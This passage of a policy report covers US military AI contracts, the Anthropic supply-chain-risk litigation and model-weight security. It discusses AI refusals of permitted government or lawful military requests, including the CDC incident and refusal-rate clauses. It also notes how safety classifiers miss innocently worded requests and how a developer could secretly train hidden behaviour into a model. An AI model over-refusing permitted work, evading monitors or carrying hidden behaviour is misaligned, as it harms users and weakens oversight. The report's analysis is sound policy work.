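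Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. DefenseScoop reported that several defensive systems are also exempt, including supervised weapons that protect bases from sudden mass attacks. Senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", a provision that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called a loophole. DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

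On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how a directive rewritten in 90 days would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that an ally might withdraw access to its bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to provoke an accident. The deadline passed in early September. There was no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

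The number of weapons under the directive will probably grow. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 1, 2027 for the command's initial capability.

### The contracts and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though actual payments can be far lower. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop AI agents for national security missions, but the Pentagon didn't specify which ones.

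The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts outside the normal federal purchasing rules. These suit experimental work, but the journalist Jack Poulson has pointed out that they don't appear on the government's public spending website.

The Pentagon adopted the phrase "any lawful use" as policy on January 9, 2026. It issued three memoranda on AI and innovation that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One of them, the AI strategy, gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put the phrase into every contract for AI services. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

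Under this standard a company can't add limits of its own, so only the law and the Pentagon's policies restrict how the military uses its AI. Defense One (2026) explained that AI then has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. The law forbids attacks on civilians, but it leaves a good deal of room for autonomous weapons and for analysing personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers.

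On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms to put AI on its classified networks. The firms were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle joined within hours, and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight firms. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work, and the release describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

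The announcement came before all the details were settled. A spokesperson said some companies were still finalising them, and the Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it was paying, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Warren complained that Congress had received no contract text and asked whether all eight firms had agreed to the same terms.

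### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Of these three, only OpenAI has published part of its contract for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The language in OpenAI's contract is narrower than the red lines. It allows use "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which may not mean control over each attack. It isn't clear that the clause would stop OpenAI's model from directing a weapon that has passed the Pentagon's review.

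OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which this arrangement rules out. That argument is convincing for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but less so for a weapon that keeps its link or for headquarters software that picks targets and sends them out.

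OpenAI also says its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so a later change could not loosen the limits. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, the software developer Jeremy Howard and his co-author Versweyveld (2026) concluded from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this reading appears to be incorrect. The published passage cites the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control gives no date. If Hegseth relaxes the directive, the Pentagon could argue that the contract's limits loosen too.

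The surveillance terms became stronger after the announcement. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, according to OpenAI, the parties banned "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" still leaves a gap for Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at someone else, and Warren asked the Pentagon whether the contracts allow this.

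The other two companies, xAI and Google, have not published their terms. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in February, and Google was on the May list. *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) reports, citing one source, that the Pentagon agreed in the May deals to follow its existing autonomous weapons policies and respect Americans' rights. If the companies obtained nothing else, the Pentagon only agreed to follow rules that already applied to it.

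### Usage policies and "minimal refusal rates"

A company's usage policy, its published list of forbidden uses, offers little long-term protection because the company can rewrite it. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

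Safeguards built into the model are harder to ignore than contract terms, since they work even if the user has never read the contract. But they also interfere with military work. The public version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes, which a military planner may have a lawful reason to request.

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One version of OpenAI's contract described "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document showed that both sides had signed an expanded version of the contract, with the same version number, on February 6.

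OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contained the phrase. OpenAI told The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the department had proposed the language in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The government's handling of the documents makes this difficult to confirm. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers carried a draft mark. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document without giving a date. In the contract update of February 27, the government blacked out the whole text under the same heading. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

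OpenAI's own account therefore confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Whether OpenAI ever agreed remains disputed.

The Pentagon can have a legitimate reason to ask for a low refusal rate, because an analyst who studies chemical weapons needs a model that will discuss them. But a refusal rate is a poor way to specify what the Pentagon needs. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests, 20 of which would break the contract. A model that refused only those 20 would have a refusal rate of 0.2%. If the contract capped the rate at 0.1%, the model would have to answer at least 10 forbidden requests. It would be better to measure separately how often the model refuses permitted requests and how often it answers forbidden ones.

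Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI says it doesn't provide the Pentagon with models that lack safety training.

### Why a promise is hard to check on a classified network

On its commercial service, a company can watch for misuse across all its accounts and call in outside experts. A classified network is separate from the public internet, and its logs stay inside it, where only people with the right clearance and a work-related need may read them. An engineer who noticed a breach could not describe it to a chief executive who lacked clearance, even if that executive had to decide whether to end the contract.

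OpenAI says its arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers, smaller models that label requests. These may catch an explicit request to track an American citizen, but they are much weaker when the wording is innocent. A request to "count the vehicles in this picture" could be part of a training exercise, a routine report or preparation for a strike, and the model receives the same picture each time.

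Users can access a developer's AI through another company's software. The military used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks through Maven, a toolkit from the contractor Palantir. Biddle recounts that Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

OpenAI's February amendment allows its engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. But their job is to help the military use the system, and someone who depends on good relations with a unit is not an ideal person to inspect it. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The papers released so far on Google and xAI have no such section, but that proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies'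 agreements on classified networks.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if it found a breach, but a lawsuit would depend on classified evidence, which the government can ask a court to exclude. Employees can take a complaint to an inspector general or, through set channels, to Congress. An inspector general with full access to the logs could also check compliance routinely and publish the number of breaches without describing the operations. OpenAI's published terms do not provide for this.

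### When the layers conflict

An officer asks a model to rank 40 enemy vehicles for a drone strike. The law of war allows the request if the vehicles are military targets and the officer takes proper precautions. Under Directive 3000.09, the drones are semi-autonomous if the officer makes the final choice of targets. The company's contract with the military permits lawful uses. The model may still refuse because the company trained it to avoid helping people kill.

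When the model refuses, the officer has to rank the vehicles by hand or try another supplier's model. Over the following months the Pentagon has more influence, because it can switch suppliers or press the company to loosen the safeguard. If the contract forbids something that the model will do, nothing blocks the officer's request at the time, and the contract matters only if somebody discovers the violation.

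The Pentagon has been strengthening its position by adding suppliers. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the new suppliers included open-source ones. A company's threat to leave matters less when the Pentagon has several suppliers. If the model is open-weight, the company also loses control of the safeguards and the monitoring.

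Trump's June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further by telling agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in February that it has "full discretion" over its safeguards. A company that adds a filter to block a kind of request arguably prevents use of the system, and if it updates the filter without asking, it has arguably modified the system. OpenAI and the government may have settled this in text they haven't made public.

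The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This includes their work as subcontractors, and exceptions last at most a year. A company that repeatedly enforced its own limits could therefore lose far more than one contract.

### Should a supplier have a say?

The objection that voters did not choose the company is strongest during an operation, when switching off a model would amount to vetoing a strike. Some critics of military AI share this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including the choice of safeguards.

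A limit agreed before the sale is different, because the Pentagon knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere. Aircraft makers specify the speeds and loads beyond which a plane may break up, and no air force regards this as interference with its command. An AI developer gives the same sort of warning when it says its model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. American law encourages such warnings, since *Boyle* protects military suppliers from liability only if they disclosed the dangers they knew about.

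Some limits rest on judgments about civil liberties rather than engineering. For example, a company might refuse to let its model sort through Americans' location data even if the model is very good at it. Developers have no special expertise in civil liberties, but they are free to decline the work, as other businesses are, unless the government uses the Defense Production Act. In February, Anthropic declined to drop two of its limits, and the government's response went well beyond buying from another company.

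The democratic argument for "any lawful use" is also weaker while the contract terms stay secret. Congress is as much a part of the elected government as the Pentagon, and it can't judge whether the law is adequate without knowing what the contracts permit. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) and doubts it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its parties, so the next supplier may accept weaker limits on how the military uses its AI.

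It seems best to leave technical warnings to suppliers and require the Pentagon to record why it overrides one. Limits on surveillance and lethal force belong in statute, where they would apply to every supplier and survive a change of defense secretary. The annual defense bill that a Senate panel approved in 2026 would do part of this. NOTUS reports that it would write a requirement for human judgment and some of the directive's testing rules into law, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill doesn't define human judgment, so the Pentagon would still have to interpret the phrase.

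## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon barred the company from defense work, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

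### Claude's military work before the dispute

The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page judgment in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California separates the facts both sides accept from those they dispute. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the company received one of the four contracts worth up to $200 million.

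Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Claude Gov had a tool that scored requests for risk, but the tool could not block requests and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

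### The break in February

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until March 4.

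Amodei defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might cause. His main argument on surveillance was that Congress had not written the law with AI's abilities in mind, though he also thought the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

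Both sides also argued in public. Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay in January, and he discussed the subject in a newspaper interview in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

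Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the supply-chain risk designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer emails from its airline customers.

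Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth used two statutes to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," though news reports often mention a single label. Anthropic (2026) pointed this out in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. The distinction matters because the statutes have different wording and challenges under them go to different courts.

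| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
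| Notice to the supplier | The statute has no requirement of advance notice | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Against the government, August 27 | For the government, September 25 |

Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts, but they don't let it control whom contractors deal with in their other business. The government's lawyers conceded in California that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no basis in statute.

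Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's database entry on the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

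### The Pentagon's case

Michael's memorandum argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. The government offered no evidence for this, and it appears to be wrong. Anthropic's witnesses said that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they install it.

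The government's lawyers then focused on the risk that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into the next version of its model. This argument is stronger, because testers find only the problems they think to look for. The Pentagon could decline new versions, but models improve so quickly that it would soon be using an outdated one. However, the same argument applies to every AI supplier. Lin recorded that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the government was left only with its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic in particular.

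The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. The institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. This was more flexible than allowing no exceptions, but a commander under attack would reasonably object to waiting for a software company's approval.

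This argument also partly explains how Hegseth could make both threats, which Lin regarded as contradictory. Using the Defense Production Act implies that a product is essential, while the designation implies that its supplier is a danger. But a military can worry about who controls a product because it needs that product badly. It is harder to explain why Michael was close to signing a new contract the day after Hegseth declared the company an unacceptable risk.

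Two incidents served as evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software contractor reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show what concerned the executive. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

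### Anthropic's case and Judge Lin's judgment

Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its own models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

Anthropic based its legal case on the scale and motive of the government's response. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help. Instead, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and from private customers that also sold to the military.

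On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. She relied largely on the government's own statements. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

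The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a concern. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

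Lin also found that the government violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply before it acted. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and does not reach a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken procedural rules. The law requires it to tell Congress which less drastic measures it considered, but Hegseth's letters to the committees didn't discuss any. A regulation requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.

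Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action or had not been involved. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, since she had already found retaliation. She also left open whether the company had a property right in its federal business. Her judgment did not cover Section 4713, because Congress requires challenges under that statute to go to the D.C. Circuit.

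### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington case moved more slowly. At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court joined that petition to the first.

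On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had repeatedly stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute about the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

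The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement between the courts. Section 4713 applies to "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to call Anthropic an adversary. "Manipulate" is also easier to stretch than "subvert" to cover a company that openly trains its model to refuse. It is doubtful that Congress meant the word to stretch that far, because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements suggest it had different threats in mind.

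The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin looked at many of the same events and concluded that the government was punishing public criticism. But she was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which reached far beyond defense contracts, while the D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower exclusion. The Pentagon may have had a lawful reason to remove Claude from its own systems, and the government may also have set out to punish Anthropic. On due process, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

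Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The worry seems justified, because most frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests. A secretary who fell out with OpenAI, for example, could describe OpenAI in much the same terms.

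By November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

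### What the dispute changed in practice

Civilian agencies reacted to Trump's post within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the Treasury dropped it within a week, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, or until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

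Under the early court orders, MeriTalk explained in April, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could continue to work with other agencies. Defense contractors could still use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon. Officials said in September that the label still applied, and by October classified work had moved to other suppliers.

Relations with the rest of the government improved much sooner. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed several agencies on it. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos around that time, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon.

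The financial cost is uncertain. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended most of the measures. But the Section 4713 designation remained in force during that time, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business. The multibillion-dollar estimate assumed that other customers would leave too.

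Other technology companies had their own reasons to object. In a brief to the California court, their trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some members had built Claude into products they sold to the government and did not know whether they had to remove it. The associations filed a separate brief in Washington, where employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic. After the September ruling, CCIA, one of these associations, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain.

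### What a supplier can still refuse

Lin's judgment limits how the government may punish a supplier for what it says, but does not require the government to buy on the supplier's terms. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. In her March injunction, she also said that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other companies by lawful means.

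The September ruling leaves suppliers with less protection than Lin's judgment alone would suggest. While the ruling stands, the Pentagon may also be able to keep a company that refuses its terms out of its contractors' work, if it can show that the refusal makes the company's product unreliable for military use. The company can still criticise the government and sell to everyone else.

A developer that objects to some military use can therefore decline the work, but it can't expect to keep the contract. Even if Anthropic won before the full D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon could let its agreements with the company expire and require "all lawful uses" in the next ones.

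## Who protects AI models from theft and copying?

Companies do most of the work of protecting AI models from theft and copying, and the US government's public contribution so far has mainly been warnings. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, warned that Chinese companies were copying Anthropic's model. It issued the warning with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks. The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk at the time, but a government can distrust a company and still want to keep that company's work away from a rival.

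### What a rival gains

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and the developer has no more control over the copy than over an open-weight model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that, to run the copy, the thief needs only computing power and the design of the network, which the weights may reveal.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared its model with researchers in 2023, and someone put it online. The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way in 2024. No one has publicly said that a foreign intelligence service was behind either leak. That is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

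Research secrets are the techniques that make the next model better or cheaper, so they stay valuable after any one model is out of date. They are also harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these secrets are spread over code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Ding had used his work access to copy files about Google's chips and data centres over many months. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

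Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires no break-in because the company sells those answers. The copier gets part of the stronger model's ability but not its safeguards, and still has to supply its own model and the computing power to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject.

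### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. Each class has a matching security level, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

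| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as prompt software updates |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Ordinary good practice, applied everywhere |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million | Weights on a few monitored systems that few people can reach; a programme to detect insiders |
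| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption of the weights even while chips use them; tight limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The same services when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and guarded sites |

The budgets overstate what an attack costs a state, because an intelligence service reuses its tools and so spends much less on one more target than a newcomer would. RAND rated eight of the 38 methods as probably feasible only for states. The experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed a good deal about what states can do, so the requirements at levels 4 and 5 are less certain than the scale makes them look. They agreed that insiders are a serious danger.

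Commercial use makes the top security levels especially hard to reach. Weights are safest on a machine with no outside connection, but companies make money by letting millions of customers query the model online. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Even level 5 would not guarantee protection, since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly" defeat the attacks it is meant to stop.

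### Where the companies stand

Companies rarely say which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere".

Some companies have published their security goals. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. This goal is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind used the same scale in its 2025 safety framework. It recommended level 2 for several dangerous abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same.

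Probably no company had reached level 5 by late 2026. The first version of the SL5 standard, written with frontier developers and government partners, came out only in May. It focuses on work that takes years to plan, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware, and leaves many other controls to later versions.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to check any of this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules and concluded that a working system needs a capable authority, clear requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement. The United States has hardly any of these for model weights.

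### Who can supply which protection

AI companies control their own buildings, staff and computers, so they have to do the daily work of protecting their models. They can limit who reads the model weights, separate research networks from the internet, protect chips against tampering and watch for employees who download more than their jobs require. Most of these measures are expensive but familiar, since banks and chipmakers use similar ones.

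A company has much more trouble than an intelligence agency in working out who is attacking it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology, the *New York Times* reported a year later. OpenAI concluded that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI. OpenAI may well have been right, but it could not compare the intrusion with information from other victims or from spying on the attackers, as an intelligence agency can.

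Only a government can share classified warnings, grant the clearances that staff need to receive them, or do counter-intelligence, which includes finding and watching foreign agents. It can also test a company's defences with a state's tools, including software flaws that are not public.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, divides responsibility in a similar way. It argues that level 5 needs secure sites and counter-intelligence support that private companies can't arrange alone. It adds that each extra layer of protection costs much more, so companies have the least incentive to pay for the upper levels. Public funding would be one way to address this.

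In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. Little of that work is public. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance lets it handle government secrets but doesn't mean the government guards Claude's weights.

### What strong security costs

Security measures slow research. AI developers have tended to let researchers look at one another's code and results, so a useful idea can spread through a company in days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting research secrets is compartmentalisation, which means showing people only what they need for their own task. Two teams may then repeat the same failed experiment because neither knows about the other's. At the two highest security levels, companies might also have to restrict remote work,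 travel and communication, and some measures would take years of preparation.

Hiring would suffer as well, because strict vetting would exclude some researchers from China or persuade them to work elsewhere. The Justice Department's China Initiative set a bad precedent. It began in 2018 to find economic spies and ended in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias. A company that treats nationality as evidence of spying will lose good people and may overlook spies who are American citizens.

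The third drawback is a loss of openness, which affects the public as well as the company. When a company keeps its methods secret to protect them from spies, independent scientists who might have found a fault can't examine them either.

### A company that expects a state to attack

Suppose a company at level 3 expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal the weights of its new model, which fill two terabytes. Of the company's 2,000 employees, 60 can read the weights.

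The company can deal with part of the problem itself. It can cut the number of people with access to the weights from 60 to ten, require two people to approve any copy, and limit how fast data leaves the servers. At 50 megabytes a second, a thief could take the weights in about 11 hours. At one megabyte a second it would take 23 days, and the thief would have to use the entire connection, so customers would notice. That limit would still let the company send text to about 5,000 customers at once. A thief who hid the weights in 5% of that traffic would need about 15 months, and by then the model would be out of date. A service with millions of customers needs many such connections, so the company also has to monitor the total data leaving across all of them.

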